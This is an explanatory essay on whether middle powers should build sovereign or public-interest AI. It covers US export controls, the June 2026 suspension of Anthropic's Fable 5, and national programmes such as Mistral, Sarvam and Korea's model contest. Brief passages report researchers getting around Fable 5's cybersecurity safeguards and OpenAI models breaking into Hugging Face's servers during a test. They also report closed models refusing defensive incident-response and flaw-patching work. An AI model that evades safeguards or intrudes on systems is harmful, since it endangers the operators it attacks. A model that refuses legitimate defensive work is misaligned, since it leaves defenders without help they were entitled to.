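# Should middle powers build sovereign and public-interest AI?

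## What sovereign AI means and why governments fear dependence on US labs

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state can develop, run or control in line with its own interests. Dozens of governments now have a strategy for it. They worry that a few US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make the most capable AI models, and that these companies and the US government can change the terms for foreign users. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called AI a question of sovereignty at a summit in Paris in February 2025 and later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

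The worry is strongest among middle powers, countries that cannot match the US or China in AI but have enough money, talent or industry to influence how it develops. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a survey of their strategies by the London think tank Chatham House, compares sixteen countries, from Singapore, ranked third in a 2024 index of national AI capacity, to Vietnam, ranked 58th. Advice that suits countries at one end of that range may be useless to those at the other.

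A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models count changes quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most powerful public model. By 1 September, the company was selling an upgraded version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Models depend on energy, chips, data centres and data. These layers, the models themselves and the applications people use are usually called the AI stack. Chips and data centres together are called compute. Luca Belli's *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) instead divides the stack into eight layers, including connectivity, education and research, cybersecurity and safety frameworks. It defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. By that definition,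 a state with good engineers and a competent regulator already has some AI sovereignty, even if it has not trained a model.

Analysts disagree about which layers of AI a state has to control, but controlling all of them isn't feasible. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the US and China because the supply chains are too entangled, and Belli thinks it is logistically impossible for most countries.

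### Owning, hosting and switching

Governments use the word "sovereign" for at least three quite different arrangements.

South Korea takes sovereign AI to mean ownership. It announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part held by a foreign company or government.

The United Arab Emirates uses "sovereign AI" to mean something closer to hosting. It will house OpenAI's first international Stargate site, a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, but the models are OpenAI's. Britain's AI action plan combines domestic and foreign compute in three tiers: what the state owns or allocates, what private companies own inside the UK, and what foreign partners supply from abroad.

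Storing data within a country's borders does not put it beyond the reach of US authorities if an American company holds it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the US to hand over data they store abroad. According to Chatham House, the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such a demand from a foreign government would put Canada's control of its own data at risk.

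In a third sense, sovereign AI means only that a country can change supplier. The Chatham House paper lists four strategies for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Hedging requires contracts with more than one developer and software that still works when the underlying model changes, but it doesn't require a national model.

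A minister who announces a sovereign AI programme could mean any of these. They differ enormously in price, and they protect against different things.

### Public-interest AI

Public-interest AI is AI funded and governed to serve the public, with its benefits open to all, whichever country builds it. Speeches often pair it with sovereignty, but sovereignty concerns who controls a system, not whom it serves or who may use it.

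HUMAIN, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invests heavily in Arabic language models to become independent of US and Chinese products. If HUMAIN kept its best model closed and sold access to it, Saudi Arabia would have sovereign AI because a state-owned company would control the model, but a hospital in Cairo would only gain another vendor to buy from.

Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is nearly the reverse. It is a collection of open-source models for Indonesian languages, developed through a public–private partnership that includes the US chip designer Nvidia. Because anyone may use the models, they would count as public-interest AI even if all the funding came from abroad. Foreign backing does count against their sovereignty, however. If Indonesia could not train the next version without its foreign partner, it could keep running the models it has but would not control their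 further development.

Some projects satisfy both definitions. Switzerland's Apertus is a public model and is fully open, meaning its makers released the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training code, and documented the training data. Many models called "open" are only open-weight, so anyone can download and run the parameters, but the training data and code may stay secret. A foreign open-weight model can still add a lot to a country's sovereignty, because nobody else can switch off a copy on the government's own servers.

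### The company that sells to everyone

Nvidia gains under almost every definition of sovereign AI, because a country needs advanced chips whether it trains its own model, hosts OpenAI's or buys from several suppliers. Nvidia has also promoted the idea directly to governments. It agreed with Vietnam in December 2024 to open a research centre there, it has made deals in Japan around "homegrown" innovation, and according to Chatham House it presents localisation and respect for national values as the basis of its Asian partnerships.

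Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue was more than $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, over three times the previous year's figure, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand*. This was about 14% of the company's total revenue of $215.9 billion. The UK, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore contributed most. Sovereign AI revenue is probably higher now, since Nvidia's total revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 alone.

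The case for sovereign AI can be sound even when a seller promotes it, but the seller's enthusiasm is a reason to examine closely how much independence a government gets for its money when most of it goes to imported chips.

### The argument from dependence

Supporters of national AI programmes rarely set their reasoning out in full. It comes down to four premises:

1. Frontier AI will matter greatly to economies and to national security.
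2. Access to it runs through a few US companies, and through the US government that regulates them.
3. The companies or the government can withdraw that access, or use it as pressure.
4. A country with AI of its own would be free of that risk.

If all four are true, a middle power that can build its own AI has a strong reason to do so. Each needs some qualification, especially the last.

Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes building frontier AI at home, gives one of the best statements of why it matters. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that middle powers will have to keep up in three kinds of competition. Companies with weaker AI may lose to rivals with stronger AI, much as trading firms now lose to rivals that are microseconds faster. Government offices may be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges if they have no comparable AI to process them. Defenders will face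 attackers who have stolen or jailbroken near-frontier models. There is already some evidence for the security point. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had surfaced 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. If attackers had such a tool and a country's defenders did not, the attackers could find flaws first.

Leicht admits that all this is uncertain, but his case only needs to be likely enough that a careful government would not bet against it. Its weak spot is the assumption that if AI matters, having the best AI will matter too. That depends on the frontier premium, the gap in capability between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. Where that gap makes little practical difference, a government can download an open-weight model and worry much less about Washington.

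The premise about US control also holds only for frontier models, not for AI in general. Leicht says countries import AI today mainly through foreign open models, paid APIs (connections from a customer's software to a developer's servers), and ordinary consumer subscriptions. A developer can cut off the last two at will. Developers can't cut off open models this way, but Leicht thinks these are usually a generation behind, and he doubts that importers can count on US or Chinese developers to keep releasing highly capable ones.

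### Three ways to lose access

"Withdraw access" covers several dangers, which Leicht sorts by severity so that governments do not spend heavily on minor problems.

The mildest risk is higher prices or worse terms, as when a supplier raises its rates or stops offering the full-strength model. This is an ordinary problem with software vendors. In a small example, Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to accept 30-day retention of their data, a change it admitted hurt it with customers. Competition is the remedy, because a customer who can switch suppliers does not need a national model.

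The next risk is a squeeze on supply, which Leicht compares to the actions of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Running AI models takes large amounts of compute, and its owner can always use it for something else, such as training the next model or serving customers at home. An importer cannot stockpile AI capability as it might oil. Leicht suggests spreading the risk across providers in many places and accepting that some of it will remain. More domestic compute also helps, but it costs money.

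The most serious risk is a cut-off, in which an exporter ends access. Leicht compares this to Russia. He regards it as a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its AI companies' finances for a long time, so many people considered the danger remote. US policy since January 2025 offers evidence on both the squeeze and the cut-off.

### Chip rules that came, went and partly came back

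The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last weeks. The rule would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and new controls on the parameters of certain AI models. Industry and US allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Middle powers can take some comfort that Washington dropped a plan to ration chips to most of the world after its partners objected.

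The administration says it prefers to sell American AI abroad. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of US chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, repeated in a release on the November rule that the US wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS, 2026).

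Yet the document that repealed the diffusion rule also tightened supply by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the official reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert chips to other countries. Exporters can still sell there with a licence, and the worry about diversion to China is real. But the requirement covers Singapore, which a few months earlier was among the largest contributors to Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue.

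Morrison Foerster note that qualifying buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt from the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can. Whether or not this was intended, the exemption makes it simpler for a country to host a US company than to own the equipment itself.

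The rule also applies to existing compute. Data centres that provide significant compute to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This is fairly plain pressure, but it falls on data centre operators and concerns their Chinese customers, not the wider foreign policy of the countries where they operate.

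### The order of 12 June 2026

A control on models provided the clearest test of a cut-off. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude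 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government was concerned that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could do the same things, and it objected to recalling a commercial product on such grounds. It then trained a new safeguard and negotiated. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

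When access to Mythos 5 resumed, who got it first depended on nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that American organisations regained access first, while the company was still working with the government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones. The US government was only partly responsible for the restriction, because Anthropic had limited Mythos to chosen partners from the start. In September, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners.

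The episode is weak evidence that the US will use AI against its allies. The order responded to a safety complaint about one product, and American customers lost access to it too. Neither Anthropic's account nor The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a demand on any foreign government. Any other motives are unclear. The Next Web cites an unconfirmed report of fears that a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos, and Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon in January over who decides how its products are used. Either motive would be a matter of American security politics that affected foreign users only incidentally.

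The damage was also limited. The controls lasted 18 days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so foreign customers lost some of the advantage of a frontier model but could still use AI. The exporter suffered too, much as Leicht would have predicted. Paying customers went elsewhere while the flagship was frozen, and several outlets attributed the reversal partly to worry that foreign rivals would gain ground. Soon after the order, the White House adviser David Sacks had written that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as possible.

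The same episode is strong evidence that access can disappear. Foreign users had no notice, and nobody could have told them on 12 June that the wait would be 18 days rather than 18 months. As Anthropic described it, the order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier the same month. Middle powers had no part in the settlement between Anthropic and the US government, in which Anthropic promised American officials expanded access to its most capable models before release.

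A shutdown harms a government that relies on the model to defend its networks, even if that government wasn't the target, and the motive matters less to it than how soon access returns. The order confirms half of the third premise. The US can withdraw access to a frontier model and has done so within hours, but nobody has yet shown that it would do this to extract a concession from an ally.

According to Rieger, some Canadians concluded from the shutdown that middle powers must secure guaranteed access to foreign frontier models, while others concluded that relying on US technology was itself the mistake. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the shutdown a "massive wake-up call". He has a commercial interest because Cohere sells an alternative to US models, but others shared his alarm.

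### Would a national model remove the risk?

The June order helps compare the three meanings of "sovereign". Local hosting would not have helped, because the directive applied based on the user's nationality, not the machine's location. A US company running Fable 5 in Abu Dhabi would still have had to obey it. The ability to switch would have helped a good deal, because a customer could have moved to an older Claude model or another developer within the day. It would help less if Washington restricted several US companies at once, leaving only Chinese, open or domestically built models.

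The fourth premise is right that only a country's own model, or an open-weight copy on its own servers, would have been wholly beyond the order's reach. But the model would still run on chips that American companies design, and advanced chips are a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. Buying from factories outside the US does not easily avoid US control, because the November rule kept the worldwide scope of an older control that extends US jurisdiction to certain chips made abroad with American technology. The rule also restricts how chips are used after delivery, so a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale can need a licence for equipment it already has.

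A country that builds its own model therefore shifts its dependence from the model to the chips. This is safer in one respect, because a cutoff takes effect more slowly. A foreign provider can end access to a model on its servers overnight, but chips in a national data centre keep working after the exporter stops selling them. The country first loses the ability to add or replace chips, and has months or years to respond.

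Whether that is worth the price depends on how much of the economy the government wants to cover. Leicht thinks a country that ran everything on its own models and compute in peacetime would be broke by the time the emergency came. He would still keep high-security data centres in reserve for national security work, along with a fast follower somewhere among the country's dependable allies. A fast follower is a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at much lower cost. His example for Europe is the French developer Mistral, which would serve as a joint fallback for several states.

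## What national AI programmes have built

More than 60 countries have published an AI strategy, but only a handful have set aside money for sovereign compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). To judge the programmes that got further, it helps to ask how much public money the government committed and how much it has spent, which layer of the AI stack it paid for, how the best resulting model compares with the frontier, and who uses that model by choice.

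The most convenient measure for comparison with the frontier is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. It now combines nine tests, from coding and office work to physics and factual recall. The company overhauled the index on 27 October 2026, and 60% of the tests are now private or have secret answers, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Scores from before and after the overhaul are not comparable.

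### France backs a private company

Macron's remark about vassalage implies that a country that relies on even a friendly supplier for essential technology gives up some of its freedom to decide, because the supplier sets the terms. France has put its hopes in a private company, Mistral, rather than a state laboratory. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in Paris in 2023.

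The French state helps Mistral as an investor, a customer and a promoter. It holds an indirect stake, and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, is a shareholder. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 to use Mistral's models. In February 2025, President Macron urged people on television to download the company's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. At a conference in November 2026, an interviewer called Mistral "sort of a personal project of Macron's". Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denied this and said Macron had helped in the way the US president promotes American technology, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). Whether Mistral's support depends on Macron matters because France elects a new president in April 2027 and Marine Le Pen leads the polls. Mensch expects European support to continue whoever wins.

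The total public spending on these programmes is hard to estimate. Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment at the Paris summit, but nearly all of it was private, and much of it foreign. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million of its own, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory compared with the hundreds of billions being invested in American AI.

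Private investors provide far more. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the American firm PSG Equity as co-leads, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The round includes some public money, since Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part and the European Commission helped set up the Scaleup fund, but the announcement does not list each investor's contribution.

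Mistral spends much of its money on compute. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris. It has also secured 96 megawatts of capacity at a second site, due to open in early 2028. According to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), this capacity is a more solid asset than a place in the model rankings, because Mistral can decide where its computing happens and sell the surplus. Microsoft has already agreed to use part of the capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars.

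### How good is Mistral's best model?

Mistral published the weights of Large 4, its best model, on 29 October 2026. It scores 26 on the current Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. That is 32 points below Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap to the frontier is larger still because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index at the end of October. Large 4 is nevertheless a big step for the company, whose Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 5 on the same index.

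The gap is smaller in coding. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Mistral says three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's score from 28%, and that it trained the model on a 10-megawatt cluster, a fraction of what its competitors use.

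Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI research, ranks Mistral Large 4 tenth of 23 models on the index. In *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), he calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China but finds the leading Chinese open models better. He is also wary of Mistral's claim about cybersecurity. Large 4 scores 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, but several closed rivals score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result partly measures whether a model will attempt it.

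Whether a model will do what it is asked does matter to people defending a network. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model. The refusals are a good argument for having a model one controls, though the open model the staff used came from Z.ai, a Chinese company.

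More than 125 large companies use Mistral's services, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. ASML also owns part of Mistral, so its purchases are weaker evidence of the product's quality than HSBC's. Mistral's vice president of science says customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for "business continuity" because they fear losing access to closed models. These companies buy from Mistral by choice, and the French programme does better than any other at attracting such customers.

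### Is Mistral still sovereign?

In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, the French technology journalist Boero (2026) asks whether Mistral is still French, pointing to its investors from the US, Asia and the Gulf. These investors include Nvidia, BlackRock and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a minority shareholder can't order Mistral to cut off a French ministry. A foreign takeover would threaten future models, but French law lets the government block foreign purchases of companies working on critical technologies, including AI.

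The chips are a more serious weakness. The 13,800 chips near Paris come from Nvidia, as do the thousands more in the Microsoft deal. La Clé Publique argues that a sovereign country needs enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice, but does not have to make every transistor. By that standard, a country that imports chips is much better off than one that also rents almost all its computing from foreign cloud companies. That seems right, but a long embargo on chips would still hurt Mistral, and the computing power it has promised to Microsoft may be hard to reclaim in an emergency.

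### India subsidises compute

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion at the time). More than two-fifths was for compute. Private data-centre companies buy most of the chips and offer them through a public portal. Start-ups and researchers apply for time on them, and the state pays up to 40% of the bill. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000 chips, and users paid about ₹65 an hour on average, well under a dollar.

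Spending started slowly. The mission's budget for 2024–25 was about ₹552 crore, and the finance ministry later revised it to ₹173 crore.

Foreign governments also contribute. In February 2026, G42, a state-owned technology group in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set up an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India with the US chip company Cerebras. The funding is Emirati and the chips are American, but the machine will operate under Indian rules and its data must stay in India. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) takes the deal as a sign that countries can avoid depending wholly on the US or China without being self-sufficient.

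The mission also chooses companies to build national models. In April 2025 it picked Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips. Sarvam adapted its earlier model, Sarvam M, from one of Mistral's. In February 2026 it announced two models that it had trained from scratch in India, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which anyone can download and reuse. The same month, BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, a smaller model that covers 22 Indian languages.

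Sarvam 105B scored 18 on the Intelligence Index in April, up from 8 for Sarvam M, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120B, a model of similar size, scored 33. Sarvam 105B scored 1.5% on a hard test of coding agents, and it often gave wrong answers when it should have declined to answer. It has no score on the current index, but would probably score close to zero. This is a rough estimate based on Mistral Small 4, which scored 27 in April, nine points more than Sarvam 105B, and now scores 4.

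India's government has other priorities for AI, though, which Chatham House describes as health care, farming, social welfare and linguistic diversity. A telephone service that advises farmers in Marathi needs to handle speech well more than it needs to answer graduate-level physics questions. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, reports that Sarvam's document-reading and speech systems beat Google's Gemini and ChatGPT on tests geared to Indian languages. The article is close to promotional, and the tests cover the tasks Sarvam built the systems for, but the Indian state does need those tasks done.

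It is less clear who has chosen to use the models. Sarvam offers the larger one in its own app, Indus, and in April API access to it was free. Free use shows some interest but doesn't show that customers would pay.

### Should India build models at all?

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and architect of India's digital identity system, has argued since 2024 that India should leave building large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. A model loses its value within about a year, but a good public service built on it can switch to a better model. India's digital identity and payment systems, which gained users by being cheap and useful, are a successful precedent.

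Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, replied in January 2025 that Nilekani was wrong to push Indians away from training models. He argued that engineers learn to train models by training them, and that a country that never tries will depend on those who did.

The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis shares Leicht's doubt that developers will keep releasing good open models. If they stopped, an organisation that has to keep its AI on its own machines would be stuck with an ageing model unless it could train a new one.

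The April scores support both men. An Indian start-up that wanted the best model to build its product on would have done better with gpt-oss-120B than with Sarvam 105B. But Sarvam went from adapting a French model to training its own, the skill Srinivas wanted India to acquire. The value of that skill depends on whether developers keep releasing good open models.

### South Korea and Japan

Since 2025 South Korea's science ministry has run a contest in which teams build AI models from scratch, receive state support and face elimination. On 18 August 2026 it advanced Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research to the next phase, with 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the three teams, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). That award is small compared with the $75 billion the government has announced for sovereign AI.

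The ministry eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies even though its model had the highest benchmark score, so the government was evidently considering more than benchmark performance. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index that month, ahead of Upstage's model at 42, SK Telecom's at 35 and LG's at 31, according to the Korean newspaper Money Today (2026).

Motif and Upstage then had the best models outside the US and China. But in October, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) described a preview of Large 4 as the best model outside those two countries, with only 38 points. Both reports can be right only if the scoring changed in between, so it's unclear whether France or South Korea is ahead.

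Popular demand is also hard to judge. SK Telecom (2025) advertised a "20 million-user service foundation" when it presented an earlier model. These people already used the phone company's services and may not know or care which model is behind them.

Japan is more interested in applying AI. Since 2024, its economy ministry's GENIAC programme has paid part of domestic developers' computing costs. Chatham House attributes the policy to a sharp fall in the working population and existing strengths in robotics. A Japanese model that automated factory work would justify the spending even if it scored badly on general tests.

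### Germany and Canada

The German company Aleph Alpha shows how a national champion can fail. In November 2023 it announced funding of more than $500 million from backers including Bosch, SAP and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, and politicians treated it as Germany's answer to OpenAI. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that just having a European language model was not enough of a business. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and government offices use AI models from any developer.

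Germany's former AI champion has since combined with Cohere of Toronto, which sells models that businesses can run privately on their own machines. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says the deal accelerated Europe's push for independence from American companies. This is an odd kind of independence for Germany, because the company now relies on a Canadian partner, though that may not matter to a customer who wants a supplier outside the US.

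Canada's government mostly pays for compute. In 2024 it promised up to C$2 billion for public supercomputers, private data centres and a fund that helps smaller companies buy computing time. It committed up to C$240 million of this to Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, for capacity in a Canadian data centre that the American company CoreWeave would run. The money supports a domestic developer, but part of it pays for computing that depends on a foreign company, and the strategy should reduce that kind of dependence.

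### Britain and the European Union

Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, with up to £500 million to back British AI companies and give researchers data and compute. The unit will have succeeded if some of those companies become hard for others to do without, but it will take years to know. Britain has not tried to build a national frontier model, and Chatham House considers a fully homegrown system unrealistic for the country on economic and practical grounds.

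The EU has announced the largest sums. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI to "mobilise" €200 billion, of which about €150 billion consisted of pledges from private investors. InvestAI includes a €20 billion fund for as many as five gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Private companies would cover much of their cost as well.

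EuroStack, sometimes mentioned alongside InvestAI, is a proposal with no budget. In 2025, a group led by the economist Francesca Bria suggested that Europe spend €300 billion over ten years on its own chips, cloud services, software and AI, and that public bodies buy European products first. Such a rule would give European developers customers, but it would also make it impossible to tell who uses their products by choice.

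| Programme | Public money | What it mainly pays for | Best-known model and index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €655m announced in June 2026, plus an indirect stake in Mistral | Models and compute, alongside much larger private sums | Mistral Large 4: 26 (current index) |
| India | About ₹10,372 crore over five years; ₹173 crore in the revised 2024–25 budget | Compute subsidies and models | Sarvam 105B: 18 (April 2026) |
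| South Korea | $75bn announced in 2025 | Models, with the whole stack as the aim | Motif 3: 47 (August 2026) |
| Canada | Up to C$2bn announced in 2024 | Compute | Cohere's Command A+ |
| Britain | Up to £500m announced in 2025 | Start-ups, data and compute | No national model |
| EU | €20bn planned for gigafactories | Compute | OpenEuroLLM, a multilingual series |

### What counts as success

Supporters of these programmes want AI that works in local languages, that public bodies can use safely, and that leaves the country with skilled people and a new industry. They rarely promise to catch up with the US.

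The programmes have made some progress on language coverage. Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. However, American and Chinese models also handle many languages, so a national model has to outperform them to be worth the money. Sarvam's speech and document systems are the best candidates so far for doing that.

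Large 4 also meets the need for secure use, because a ministry can run it on computers cut off from the internet, but so can any other open-weight model, including the Chinese ones that outscore it. Nolan reports Mistral's response that someone could have altered a Chinese model to leak secrets, and that China may restrict exports. Tampering is a reasonable worry for a defence ministry, but export restrictions would affect only future models.

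South Korea has probably done the most to build skills. Four Korean developers scored above 30 in August, and Artificial Analysis credited domestic talent, public investment and pressure from the state contest, according to Edaily. In industry, Mistral is the clearest success and Aleph Alpha the clearest failure, though both had political backing.

Skeptics judge national programmes by their distance from the frontier, and by that measure none has succeeded. Le Fil IA reports that on the new index, which keeps more of its answers secret, the gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26. The wider gap affects governments that download a free model as much as those that pay for their own, and it suggests that earlier tests overstated how well both kinds of model perform.

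## Public-interest AI: Current AI, open models and their critics

France, India and South Korea are funding their own AI industries. Some foundations, campaigners and university researchers want governments to fund AI that anyone may use, and care much less which country makes it. They usually call this public AI.

Supporters of public-interest AI argue that AI is becoming basic infrastructure, so people who can't use it will lose out at work, at school and in dealing with the state. Private owners build for customers who can pay, and neglect some languages and needs. Public money can fund shared data, tools and models that fill those gaps and are free to all.

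This does not require a national model. A trained model is a file, and copying it to Nairobi takes nothing away from the original in Zurich. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, put the software of the World Wide Web into the public domain in 1993, and no country had to build its own web afterwards. Supporters like the comparison, though it is slightly too favourable to public AI. The web's protocols cost almost nothing to keep using, whereas a model becomes outdated within about a year, and somebody has to pay for the computing time behind every answer.

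The evidence that private companies neglect some users is mixed. The Gates Foundation warns that if a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a poorly trained model could translate this as having "thrown away water" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Yet Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation are among the 60 partners in a coalition the foundation has formed to fix such problems. Google has also been funding a project to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India.

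Companies do serve neglected languages, at least when philanthropy or a future market gives them a reason. But they can stop at any time, so a health ministry can't rely on their support when it plans its services. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that companies are unreliable providers for these languages than the claim that they neglect them.

### What Current AI has raised

The best-known attempt to act on these ideas is Current AI, a non-profit foundation launched at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. Its founder, Martin Tisné, was then France's special envoy for public-interest AI and also ran the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously led AI strategy at Mozilla.

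The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), describes Current AI as a $400 million investment. The core partners were the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The announcement separately lists Germany, Switzerland, Kenya, Nigeria and other states as country partners, without amounts. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France gave €100 million, which is about a quarter of the total.

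The total has barely grown since. Current AI (2025) described itself as backed by "over $400 million" in July 2025, and a year later Stanciuc reported that commitments "now top $400m". The goal is $2.5 billion over five years. After 17 months, Current AI had reached about 16% of that, and would need nearly $600 million a year from then on to reach the goal by early 2030. Mistral raised more than the five-year goal in a single funding round in September.

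All these figures are for money promised, and it is unclear how much the funders have paid in. Current AI can't have spent much of it by July 2026, when Stanciuc wrote that it had "just started spending". Some delay is normal for a new international body, and Current AI had to name an interim committee in May 2025 before it could do much else. Progress has still been slow given the "critical window" for shaping AI that Tisné described in the launch statement.

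### A handheld device and a chatbot

Tisné's original plan put data first. He told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck for public AI. Governments hold datasets that could help with work such as cancer research or policy analysis, but the public can't easily access them. He also wanted to fund audits of AI systems and small models for particular uses, which need less energy and are easier to make safe.

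Current AI's most visible work has been on products. In India it works with Bhashini, a government programme that supplies translation, speech recognition and similar services to other public bodies. India's Press Information Bureau describes Bhashini as national digital infrastructure for people who can't read or type easily, or whose language or accent most software can't handle. Current AI and Bhashini developed Sunno Sutra, a handheld device that answers spoken questions in Indian languages without an internet connection, and unveiled it at India's AI summit in February 2026.

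Sunno Sutra is a reference design for others to build on. Asianet Newsable reports that Bhashini, Current AI and their partner Kalpa Impact have since opened a competition for uses in farming, health care, education and government. Twenty teams will get developer kits, and the winners can receive prizes worth up to 8 million rupees (less than $100,000) and perhaps a trial with a government department. This is a cheap experiment for a foundation with $400 million in commitments. It also fits the argument for public AI unusually well, because a village without a reliable connection can't use a cloud service, whatever the price.

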